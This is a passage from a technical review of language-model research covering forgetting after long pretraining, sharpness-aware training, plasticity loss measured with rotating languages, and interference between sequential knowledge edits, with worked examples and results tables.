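Han and colleagues measured how well models learned new tasks, whereas the overtraining studies by Rofin and Watts mainly measured what models forgot. Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones. Weight decay may therefore help for reasons unrelated to sharpness. Han and colleagues found that weight decay made information such as a text's topic easier to recover from a model's internal activity with a linear formula. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that simple adapters learn a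 rule when such a formula can already recover the answer.

Han and colleagues warn that for models that are very large or trained for extremely long, lower pretraining loss may matter more than greater adaptability. The best setting also fell as training got longer, and 140 tokens per parameter is still far below what OLMo-1B received.

### Training for flat regions

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, reduces sharpness directly. Each training step has four parts:

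1. Calculate the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short, fixed distance uphill.
3. Calculate the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take a downhill step using the second gradient.

In a narrow valley the loss rises a lot over that short distance, so the method favours wide valleys. It roughly doubles the computation needed for training because every step requires two gradients.

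Watts and colleagues explain why this should reduce forgetting. After long pretraining the slope of the loss is close to zero, so its rise during fine-tuning depends mainly on curvature:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^2\,\kappa$$

where d is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature in the direction they move. Halving the curvature halves the forgetting, and halving the distance cuts it to a quarter. In tests on 60-million-parameter models, the formula usually overestimated the forgetting, especially after long pretraining. SAM did reduce the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, though, which supports the explanation.

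Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with either SAM or the standard method, AdamW. When they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models to the same loss on StarCoder, pretraining loss rose by 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the AdamW model. SAM's advantage grew as pretraining got longer. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so slower learning doesn't fully explain the advantage.

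Much of the benefit remained when Watts and colleagues used SAM only while the learning rate was falling, which added about 10% to the compute used for training. They then took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with this method. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored 42.9 on general benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for the ordinary version. Fine-tuning then caused less forgetting in the SAM version, by 31% on the maths problems in MetaMath, 22% on another maths dataset and 35% on Tülu-3, a set of instructions. Quantization to four bits also did 40% less damage to it.

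SAM didn't reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on MusicPile, a music dataset. This is surprising because MusicPile had shown some of the largest gains in the small models, while Tülu-3 had shown the smallest. Part of the reversal may be due to measuring forgetting by loss in the small models and by benchmark scores in the larger one. Even so, the small-model experiments were a poor guide to which datasets would benefit at 1 billion parameters.

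### Changing the fine-tuning instead

Most developers who fine-tune a model didn't pretrain it, so they can't change how sharp it is, but they can change how they fine-tune it. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment but changed the task gradually. They began fine-tuning on the pretraining loss and shifted step by step to the loss on the new instructions. They also tried replay, which mixes a fixed share of pretraining text into the new data throughout.

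Performance again fell with longer pretraining under ordinary fine-tuning, but it stayed level or rose with the gradual change. With that change, the checkpoint with the longest pretraining gave the best result on one of the two instruction datasets. Replay also reduced the decline. So the same checkpoint can be the worst or the best starting point, depending on how fine-tuning begins. Both replay and the gradual change require pretraining text or something like it, which the developers of many models don't release.

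Lower learning rates can also prevent most forgetting in larger models. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A lower learning rate with fewer examples per step scored 1 point less on the new task than the highest-scoring settings, but kept 9 points more of the model's earlier abilities. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gentler settings avoided almost all forgetting and gave a larger gain than the harsher ones. Joshi and colleagues didn't compare lengths of pretraining. But Llama-3.1-8B is a close successor to the model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, so severe forgetting is evidently avoidable even after very long pretraining.

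The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) found that small models fine-tuned with methods based on Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, forgot 1.6 to 2.1 times as much as those fine-tuned with AdamW, even at the same loss on the new data. Forgetting was usually greatest after fine-tuning on code or maths and smallest after music.

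### Is the length or the recipe to blame?

There is stronger evidence that the training recipe makes a model harder to fine-tune than that longer pretraining does. With the amount of text held fixed, changing the learning-rate schedule or using SAM greatly reduced forgetting. SmolLM3's sharpness did not increase over trillions of tokens until its learning rate fell. Patil and colleagues removed the original decline in OLMo-1B without changing its pretraining.

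Length still seems to matter when the learning rate is lowered in the usual way. Springer and colleagues trained small models with a learning rate that always ended at zero, and longer runs still produced more fragile models. Watts and colleagues found the same with AdamW. These results don't fully separate the effect of length from that of low learning rates, because both groups lowered the learning rate gradually over the whole run. A run four times as long therefore also takes four times as many steps at low learning rates, which gives the model more time to settle into sharp valleys.

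A cleaner experiment would train models at a constant learning rate for different lengths of time, lower the rate over the same number of steps in each, and then fine-tune them all. If forgetting still increased with length, the extra text would be the cause. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used a similar design, but they tested quantization instead of fine-tuning, and their model was small. Long pretraining probably makes a model fragile mainly when it ends with a long period at low learning rates, and careful fine-tuning can probably avoid much of the harm.

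Fragility is also separate from plasticity loss, the declining ability to learn new material, for which researchers have proposed a different law of onset.

### What remains untested in the largest models

In the fine-tuning experiments that changed pretraining, the largest models had 8 billion parameters for a constant learning rate, 4 billion for weight decay and 1 billion for SAM. The leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers don't publish the checkpoints that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. They also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It is unknown whether long pretraining makes a model more fragile under reinforcement learning too. Springer and Watts both left that question for future work.

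Larger models may forget less, but comparisons between sizes can mislead. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Pythia models of different sizes on Korean text. After 40 million tokens, the loss on earlier material had risen by 3.1 in the 160-million-parameter model and by only 0.10 in the 12-billion-parameter model. But the larger model had received 1/75 as much new text per parameter. In a longer run at a fixed learning rate, the larger model's forgetting grew from 0.044 to 0.076 as the Korean text increased from 40 to 160 million tokens. That is still very little forgetting, but a fair test of a large model would need much longer fine-tuning as well as longer pretraining.

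## Do language models lose the ability to learn new material?

Plasticity loss is a decline in a model's ability to learn new material. Evidence of forgetting does not establish it, because a model that forgets easily may still learn quickly. Researchers first noticed plasticity loss in small networks more than two decades ago, and recent experiments found it in language models with up to 314 million parameters. It takes longer to appear in larger models, and it is unclear whether it ever appears in the largest ones. Researchers also disagree about whether long pretraining makes a model slower to learn or only more forgetful.

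### How small networks stop learning

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks, one after another, and found that the networks could become much worse at learning new tasks. In the group's further experiments, published in *Nature* in 2024, smaller networks declined sooner. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to units with little activity. Another remedy, shrink-and-perturb, shrinks all the weights and adds random noise before each new round of training.

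The decline occurs partly because units stop receiving a gradient. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function, ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Inputs that give zero produce no gradient for the unit's weights, so the unit learns nothing from them. If the sums follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit learns from half its inputs, but if the mean falls to −2, it learns from only about 2%.

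Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, explain why the mean falls. When a network that has learned one set of labels is switched to new ones, the gradient pushes many of these sums down. They had networks memorise random labels for 1,200 images and changed the labels 200 times. Accuracy over the last 20 tasks was 99% when they blocked both routes by which this push reaches the units, and 63% when they blocked only one.

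Nakatsuka and Kubo also changed the slopes of the activation functions that the network uses to calculate gradients, without changing its outputs at that moment. Restoring the slopes from early in training raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 percentage points. Giving an early network the later slopes lowered accuracy by 6 to 68 points. This is good evidence that the lost slopes cause the decline in these small networks. But they exclude networks that use the same output layer or token embeddings for every task, as language models do. In those networks, the interventions that worked acted on the shared parts.

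### Eight languages in rotation

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models on ordinary text. Their experiment repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. Train a model on 5 billion tokens of English, then on 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian.
2. Copy the model and train the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which belongs to a different language family from the other eight.
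3. Record how the copy's loss on unseen Vietnamese text falls, then discard the copy.
4. Return to the original model and start the next cycle.

The researchers measured learning by the area under the loss curve, which is smaller when the loss falls sooner. Suppose one model's loss at four equally spaced checks is 4, 3, 3 and 3, and another's is 4, 3.6, 3.2 and 3. Both end at 3, but their average losses are 3.25 and 3.45, so the second learned more slowly by this measure. The measure also counts a higher starting loss as slower learning.

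The eight models had between 5 and 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. All of them eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. Larger models improved at first because what they had learned from other languages helped. The area under the curve fell by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the largest before it began to rise.

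A falling learning rate can't explain the decline, because the rate stayed constant after a short warm-up at the start of each task. A lack of room to improve can't explain it either, because a model with little left to learn would have a low loss, but here the loss rose.

A model can reach the turning point, where its ability to learn starts to decline, long before it learns worse than it did at first. The 27-million-parameter model reached this point after 80 billion tokens, but it did not learn Vietnamese more slowly than it had after the first cycle until 320 billion tokens.

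### When the decline begins

To locate the turning points more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran extra Vietnamese tests within the cycles and smoothed the results. They counted each 5-billion-token block as one task:

| Parameters | Tasks before the decline | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 6,100 |
| 12 million | 6 | 2,500 |
| 27 million | 16 | 2,900 |
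| 39 million | 18 | 2,300 |
| 53 million | 54 | 5,000 |
| 83 million | 54 | 3,200 |
| 106 million | 62 | 2,900 |
| 314 million | 118 | 1,900 |

They then fitted a power law:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\cdot P^{0.8269}$$

where T is the number of tasks before the decline and P is the number of parameters. For a model with 1 billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, T is about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. The larger model lasts five times as long but has seven times as many parameters, so its decline begins after about 1,300 tokens per parameter instead of 1,800.

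There is strong evidence that larger models begin to decline after more training tokens, but only weak evidence that they do so after fewer tokens per parameter. If the decline always began after the same number of tokens per parameter, the exponent would be 1. The fitted exponent is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.10, and with only eight models, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

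The predictions for large models also depend heavily on the type of curve. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tried several and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its turning point. Extending three of their curves gives very different results:

| Type of curve | Typical error for the model left out | Predicted start at 1 billion parameters | Predicted start at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
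| Power law | 18 tasks | 1.8 trillion tokens | 9.0 trillion tokens |
| Logarithmic | 25 tasks | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion |
| Straight line | 31 tasks | 1.9 trillion | 12.6 trillion |

The power law predicted best, but a model with 7 billion parameters is 22 times as large as the largest model tested. The paper notes that the power law's predictions fit the overtraining results for OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. This is limited support, because those experiments measured performance after fine-tuning instead of how quickly the models learned.

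If the power law holds, some widely used models have already passed their turning points. Llama-3-8B would have reached its turning point after about 10 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens. By the end of training, it would have been only slightly worse at learning new material than it was at its best.

### Decline without a change of language

Developers usually mix their training data instead of switching abruptly from one language to another. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained their three smallest models on all eight languages at once. These models also became worse at learning Vietnamese, so plasticity loss doesn't require abrupt switches.

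The decline can take longer with mixed data. The 27-million-parameter model did worse than on its first test after 475 billion tokens of mixed data, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. For this model, 475 billion tokens is about 17,000 per parameter, roughly nine times the ratio for Llama-3-8B. The paper has no separate law for mixed data, so applying its power law to ordinary pretraining assumes the type of data makes little difference.

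### Symptoms that don't explain the decline

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues checked the models for changes that researchers had linked to plasticity loss in other networks. They counted a unit as dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of its layer's average. They also examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each earlier token affects the current prediction. A "collapsed" head concentrates its attention on very few tokens, and a "lazy" one spreads it almost evenly.

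All these symptoms appeared, sometimes in extreme form. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant. But none of the symptoms consistently matched the decline:

| Symptom | Evidence against it as the explanation |
|---|---|
| Larger weights | In the 106-million-parameter model, average weight size fell for 12 cycles after the decline began |
| Dormant units | In the 12-million-parameter model, they stopped increasing after cycle 5, but learning kept getting worse |
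| Collapsed heads | In the 106-million-parameter model, they became less common |
| Lazy heads | In the 12-million-parameter model, they increased only after the decline began |

Several causes may together make language models worse at learning new material, or the main cause may be something unmeasured. Either way, resetting dormant units may help language models less than it helps small image networks.

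Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest resets, added noise and stronger weight decay as remedies, but they didn't test them. They used the standard weight decay of 0.1 throughout. Han and colleagues found that higher weight decay improved fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that it delays the onset of plasticity loss. Some evidence supports resets in language models. *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023) found that repeatedly resetting part of the RoBERTa model during pretraining helped it learn new languages faster and from less text, especially languages very different from English.

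### Tests on larger models

In late 2026, Ren, Deng and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion parameters, but over much shorter periods of training. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, they took pretrained models and trained them on about 100 million tokens from PubMed, a database of medical research. They saved checkpoints along the way and fine-tuned each one on maths, programming and general questions. Later checkpoints learned these tasks more slowly, but learned further PubMed text as well as earlier ones did.

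Ren and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to the readout, the matrix that turns a model's internal activity into a score for each token. During training, every earlier layer receives its gradient through this matrix. They measured how much of the signal gets through as

$$R = \frac{\lVert w^{\top} g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

where g is the error in the token scores and w is the readout. If a change to the readout halves the strength of the signal that gets through, R falls to a quarter. R fell for the three other tasks during training on PubMed but not for PubMed itself. Putting the original readout back restored part of the models' ability to learn, and it helped most where R had fallen furthest (a rank correlation of 0.83).

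This may not be the same slow decline that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found, because 100 million tokens is only 2% of one of their tasks. The models could also do some maths and programming before they were trained on PubMed, and that training may have eroded those abilities. Putting back the original readout may have restored some of them, so the experiment doesn't fully separate learning from forgetting.

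In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) pretrained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters in two halves. The first half was either English or something else, such as code, maths or German, and the second was always mostly English. At all three sizes, models that started with something else ended with a higher loss on English. Harwani and Zheng conclude that early training can impair later learning. However, the models that started with English had also seen far more of it, which could also explain their lower loss. Harwani and Zheng report that each half was largely long enough for the loss to level off, which makes this explanation less likely but may not rule it out.

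One remedy was to replace 30% of training steps with English text throughout both halves of training. In the 1-billion-parameter models, this lowered the loss on English and the average loss across both kinds of data. A developer who knows what a model will need to learn later can therefore include some of it from the start, but this doesn't help with material that nobody anticipated.

### Slower to learn or quicker to forget?

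Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues interpret the decline in OLMo-1B after long pretraining as plasticity loss. Rofin and colleagues expect sharper models to learn faster as well as forget faster, which is almost the opposite interpretation. Both explanations predict worse results after fine-tuning, but only the first implies that the model has become worse at learning.

Rofin and colleagues measured forgetting but deliberately left out how well the models did on unseen examples of the new task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured learning on unseen text but did not measure forgetting.

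Other evidence is mixed. Springer and colleagues' OLMo-1B checkpoints improved steadily on questions about images, which fits Rofin and colleagues' view. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* that models became worse both at acquiring new knowledge and at retaining what they knew. They linked this to models drawing on a narrower range of their stored information as pretraining advanced. When they made the inactive sources of information more active, both abilities improved.

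A model that becomes less able to learn new material doesn't necessarily retain its existing knowledge better. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) compared the effects of letting only some parts of a model change. One set of attention weights stored less new information (2.30 bits per parameter) than the feed-forward layers (2.80), which process each token separately, but it didn't preserve old information of the same kind better.

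Both explanations could be right about different stages of training. Very long training might gradually make a model slower to learn, while lowering the learning rate at the end makes it more forgetful. The second effect still needs a direct test. Rofin and colleagues tried to produce it by lowering SmolLM3's learning rate in a short extra training run, but sharpness didn't increase. They suspect that the run was too short or that changing the training data affected the result.

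The most useful measurement would be how much text each checkpoint needs to reach a fixed loss in a language it was not trained on, with the learning rate tuned separately for each one. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose one learning rate for each model size by training new models on English. A later checkpoint might therefore have learned slowly only because that rate no longer suited it. If later checkpoints still needed more text at their best learning rates, they would have lost plasticity. If they needed no more text but forgot more of what they had learned, Rofin and colleagues' explanation would fit better.

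*Local Redundancy* (2026) proposes a test that takes less compute because it requires only one gradient calculation. The test estimates a network's capacity to fit unfamiliar data from the size of its gradient on artificial data. But a sharp model might also have large gradients, so the test may not distinguish a model that learns well from one that is merely easy to disturb.

SmolLM3 would be a good model for the full experiment, because the power law predicts that its decline would start after about 4.5 trillion tokens, long before its developers lowered the learning rate. Comparing checkpoints from before and after 4.5 trillion tokens would test the effect of long training alone, and comparing checkpoints from before and after the learning rate fell would test the effect of lowering it.

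## Do repeated edits to a model interfere with one another?

Repeated edits to a language model interfere with one another, and with early methods a few hundred edits could make a model useless. The interference arises partly from how models store facts and partly from making edits one at a time. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the second cause explains much of the failure, because a model that breaks under thousands of successive edits can often absorb the same edits when they are made all at once.

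### Facts as keys and values

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known early methods for editing facts in a model. ROME (2022) changes one fact at a time, and MEMIT (2023) can change thousands at once. Researchers call both locate-then-edit methods because they locate the layers that most influence a factual answer and then change the weights there.

The weights they alter belong to the feed-forward layers, each of which has two weight matrices. Suppose the input is "The president of the United States is". At the last word of the subject, "States", the first matrix helps produce a list of numbers called the key. The second matrix, W, turns this key k into another list, the value v, which helps later layers produce the president's name:

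$$v = Wk$$

To change the answer, the method uses gradient descent to find a new value v* that makes the model give the new name. It then changes W so that the same key produces v*. The simplest way to do this is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

where v* − Wk is the required change in the output. ROME and MEMIT also try to protect existing knowledge. They use statistics on the keys that ordinary text produces, and choose an update that disturbs the values for those keys as little as possible.

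### Two edits worked by hand

Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one. Fact A has the key (1, 0) and fact B has the key (0.6, 0.8). With weights of (2, 1), the output is 2 for both. A developer wants to change the output to 5 for A and 3 for B:

| Step | Weights | Output for A (target 5) | Output for B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Edit A | (5, 1) | 5 | 3.8 |
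| Then edit B | (4.52, 0.36) | 4.52 | 3 |
| Edit both together instead | (5, 0) | 5 | 3 |

Editing A raises its output by 3 and B's by 0.6 times as much, or 1.8, because the overlap between their keys is 0.6 (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8). One edit therefore alters two facts, which is pleiotropy in weight space.

The edits also show sign epistasis, meaning that an edit that would help the original model harms the edited one. In the original model, the right edit for B adds 1 to its output, which brings it to the target of 3. After the edit to A, B's output is already 3.8, so the same edit would take it to 4.8, further from the target. The changes to the outputs add up, as changes to traits do in Fisher's model, but their benefit depends on the distance to the target.

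An editor can avoid this mistake by recalculating the edit for B after editing A, as in the table. That corrects B but pulls A back from 5 to 4.52. Ordinary sequential editing never returns to A, but editing A and then B again would leave only 36% of this error, and further rounds would remove nearly all of it.

### How much do real edits overlap?

Facts about different subjects overlap far less than in this example. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.04 between the keys for different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With the simple update above, an edit to one subject would move another subject's output by about 4% of the intended change.

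Small effects can still accumulate. If each edit shifts an unrelated output by 4% of a typical edit, and the shifts point in random directions, their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, reaching about 1.3 times the size of a typical edit after 1,000 edits and 4 times after 10,000. If the shifts share a direction, their total grows much faster.

Edits to the same subject interfere directly with one another. Changing both Apple's chief executive and its headquarters requires two different values for almost the same key. MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, looks for a single value that gives both new answers. Liu and colleagues found that models edited this way could complete the original sentences but often failed when a user's instruction asked for the same facts.

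They attribute this to the shared value's small margin for error. For a single fact, the value could move by about 93 units on average before the model began to lose the answer, but for several facts about one subject it could move by only 23. Rephrasing the question moved it by 26. MEMIT's protection of other knowledge, which guards against pleiotropy, made the edits less robust because it magnified small differences between phrasings. When the researchers replaced this protection with a uniform penalty, the movement fell to 17.

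### Collapse after thousands of edits

In *MEMOIR*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) edited LLaMA-3-8B one fact at a time, using questions from the ZsRE dataset. Their overall score is the average of three measures, each between 0 and 1. Reliability measures whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question, generalization measures whether it does so when the question is rephrased, and locality measures whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

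| Method | 1 edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 7,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not reported |
| AlphaEdit | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| WISE | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GRACE | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| MEMOIR | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

MEMIT's score of 0.00 means the model had lost the new facts and no longer answered unrelated questions as before. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, restricts each update to directions that leave a set of existing keys unaffected. This delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

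Averaging scores for reliability, generalization and locality can hide a serious weakness. GRACE stores edits outside the model's weights and applies them when an input closely matches a stored one. After 15,000 edits, it had a reliability of 0.99 and a locality of 1.00, but a generalization of only 0.28. A method that left the model unchanged would also have perfect locality.

MEMOIR limits interference by keeping edits partly separate. It leaves the original matrix unchanged and adds a second one that starts at zero. Each edit changes only 4,096 of the new matrix's 14,336 columns. The activity that the question produces determines which columns change, and the method saves this pattern of columns. If a new question produces a similar pattern, the model uses the columns for that edit. Otherwise, it doesn't use the added matrix.

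Two random sets of this size would share about 29% of their columns, so some interference remains. Much of MEMOIR's success comes from switching the edits off when a question is unrelated to them. When Wang and colleagues removed the matching step, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.68. MEMOIR must also store a growing list of patterns, so each edit adds a little to the system as well as changing its weights.

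### Damage to the dominant directions

A study from January 2026 offers one explanation of why editing eventually destroys abilities that have nothing to do with the edited facts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of separate channels:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

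Each channel detects one input direction vᵢ and produces one output direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The dominant directions are those with the largest σᵢ.

In LLaMA-3-8B, the strongest channels, which made up 5% of the total strength, alone recovered 62.6% of the model's performance on four language tests. Some of these tests have only two answers to choose from, so guessing may account for part of that figure. Random changes to the dominant directions did much more harm than equally large changes to the weak ones.

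Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT, in rounds of 100. Both the success of the edits and the model's general abilities fell rapidly after about 1,000 edits. The matrix's dominant directions gradually rotated, ending almost at right angles to their original positions. But the overall similarity of the dominant part of the matrix to the original fell sharply only after about 1,500 edits, later than performance did, so the timing doesn't establish that the rotation caused the collapse.

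Protecting these directions provides stronger evidence. The researchers' method, REVIVE, takes the update from any locate-then-edit method and removes every component that involves a dominant input or output direction. In a matrix with ten channels, protecting the strongest two would remove 36 of the 100 possible components. With this filter, MEMIT still had a success rate of 83% on ZsRE after 10,000 edits, and Zhang and colleagues report that REVIVE remained effective after 20,000. This supports their account, although the filter also makes the updates smaller, which could help by itself.

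### From 20,000 edits to 2 million

Another approach is to change fewer layers. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that with existing methods, LLaMA-3 began to lose both general and edited knowledge after about 5,000 of 20,000 edits. HiEdit trains a small network to choose which layers each edit changes. It performed 8.48% better on average than RLEdit, the method it builds on, while changing half as many layers per edit.

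StableEdit, described in *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, May 2026), instead removes what successive edits have in common. For each new fact, it starts from the gradient that shows how a layer's output should change. It keeps a running estimate of the average gradient and its spread, subtracts the average, and rescales the rest so that no direction dominates. It then calculates an update with a penalty on large weight changes.

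A component shared by all edits is dangerous because it accumulates with every edit. Suppose each edit pushes the output by 3 units in a common direction and by 1 unit in a different random direction. After 1,000 edits, the common pushes add up to 3,000 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and add up to about 32. Subtracting the average push from each edit removes the 3,000 units.

In tests on LLaMA-3-8B with the WikiBigEdit dataset, StableEdit's success rate fell from 81% after about 17,000 edits to 72% after 500,000. On the UltraEditBench dataset, results for LLaMA-3 and Mistral-7B stayed fairly stable from 50,000 to 2 million edits. All these tests applied edits in groups of 100, so 2 million edits took 20,000 updates.

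Ma and colleagues also found that earlier edits could help later ones. Two methods that use this kind of normalization did better on the second half of a sequence when they had made the first half than when they started in the middle. The researchers' explanation is that early edits improve the running estimates, so the editing method improves rather than the model becoming easier to change. In support of this, StableEdit did almost as well when it practised on made-up medical facts before making general edits.

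The paper's evidence that normalization prevents collapse is less clear. Removing it from StableEdit cut the success rate on Mistral-7B from 78.9% to 39.1%. But the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and the two models' other scores were almost identical, so the edits had barely taken effect. The test shows that StableEdit needs normalization to make edits at its chosen settings, but not what happens when equally strong edits accumulate without it.

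### Making all the edits together

Batch editing calculates one update for all the new facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared this with editing LLaMA-3-8B one fact at a time. The editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits when applied sequentially, while batch editing still worked at 10,000.

They then showed that a sequential method can give exactly the same result as a batch. With equal weight on new and existing knowledge, their update simplifies to

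$$W_{j+1} = W_j + (v_{j+1} - W_j k_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

where the matrix A summarises the protected keys and the keys from every edit so far, including the new one. The bracket is the change that the new fact still needs after the earlier edits. Multiplying by the inverse of A steers the change away from directions that earlier edits use.

In the worked example, suppose A contains only the two edited keys. The edit to fact A sets the weights to (5, 1), and fact B then needs a change of −0.8. The formula multiplies this change by (0, 1.25), which lowers the second weight by 1 and leaves the first unchanged. The weights become (5, 0), the same as when both edits are made together, and fact A keeps its output of 5.

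The method doesn't need to store every earlier key, because A stays the same size however many edits it summarises. For LLaMA-3, whose keys have 14,336 numbers, A has about 206 million entries for each edited layer. The developer also has to keep the original weights, because the keys and values must come from the unedited model. The equivalence is exact only when the method edits one layer or treats several layers independently, and rounding errors can build up over many updates.

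Liu and colleagues also calculated how much the weights could grow in the worst case. If a method ignores earlier edits, the limit on growth is proportional to the number of edits, so it becomes 100 times larger between 100 and 10,000 edits. If the method takes earlier keys into account in the usual way, the limit grows logarithmically and becomes 1.8 times larger over the same range. The limit stays constant for the method that matches batch editing. These limits assume that the keys and required changes stay bounded, which can fail as a model approaches collapse.

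Much of the apparent stalling therefore came from the editing procedure. LLaMA-3 could store 10,000 new facts, but the sequential methods couldn't find weights that stored them all. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that edit by fine-tuning. These methods usually train on one fact until the model learns it and then move on, so later facts can overwrite earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set of facts repeatedly in small groups. According to the paper, new facts rarely arrive strictly one at a time in practice.

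The comparison with evolution is limited because a lineage has to build on the mutations it already has, while a developer who keeps a list of edits can return to the original model and reapply them all. Slow progress under sequential editing is therefore poor evidence that the model itself has become hard to improve.

Some interference remains even with the new method. On Qwen3-8B, its success rate on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. Locality, which measures how well nearby knowledge survives the edits, was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and fell to 8.8% after 10,000, so matching batch editing doesn't guarantee that this knowledge survives.

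One matrix can also store only a limited number of facts exactly. In the worked example, two weights can satisfy two independent edits, but usually not a third. Similarly, a matrix with 14,336 inputs can usually give exact chosen values for at most 14,336 independent keys. A model can hold more facts than this because values needn't be exact and edits can use several layers, but the compromises increase as more facts are added.

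### What editing scores miss

High editing scores can greatly overstate how well a model uses its new facts. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built QAEdit from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Each edit started from the original model, so earlier edits couldn't interfere. Six methods that typically scored about 96% under the usual evaluation averaged only 38.5% on Llama-2-7B when the model had to write its answers as it normally would.

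One reason is teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer when it predicts the next one. Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model gets each right 90% of the time after a correct beginning. Its score with teacher forcing is 90%, but without it the model writes the whole answer correctly only 66% of the time. The usual evaluation also stops the model once its answer is as long as the correct one, which hides later errors such as endless repetition of the right name. In one comparison on LLaMA-3-8B, letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered ROME's score from 95% to 48%.

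The gap was largest for some methods that store edits in added components. On LLaMA-3-8B, GRACE fell from 99.9% to 1.8% and WISE from 91% to 12%. GRACE's reliability of 0.99 after 15,000 edits may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use. These tests predate MEMOIR and StableEdit, whose main results also use conventional scores, so both could perform much worse with normal generation.

Sequential editing did even worse. After 1,000 single edits, a form of fine-tuning averaged 40.5% on QAEdit across three models, while all the other methods averaged only about 9%. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 100 facts in five groups, later groups of edits erased earlier ones and were less successful themselves. On LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuning with single edits scored only 23%. MEMIT worked best on that model with all its edits in one batch, but neither method reached 30% after 1,000 edits at any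 batch size. Batch editing therefore solves only part of the problem, at least for these older methods.

A high score for unrelated knowledge can also be misleading, because it doesn't show that the edits left everything else alone. StableEdit raised Mistral-7B's specificity on UltraEditBench, its accuracy on supposedly unrelated questions, from 31% to 68%. Besides individual facts, the edits had probably taught the model something general and useful about how to answer that kind of question.

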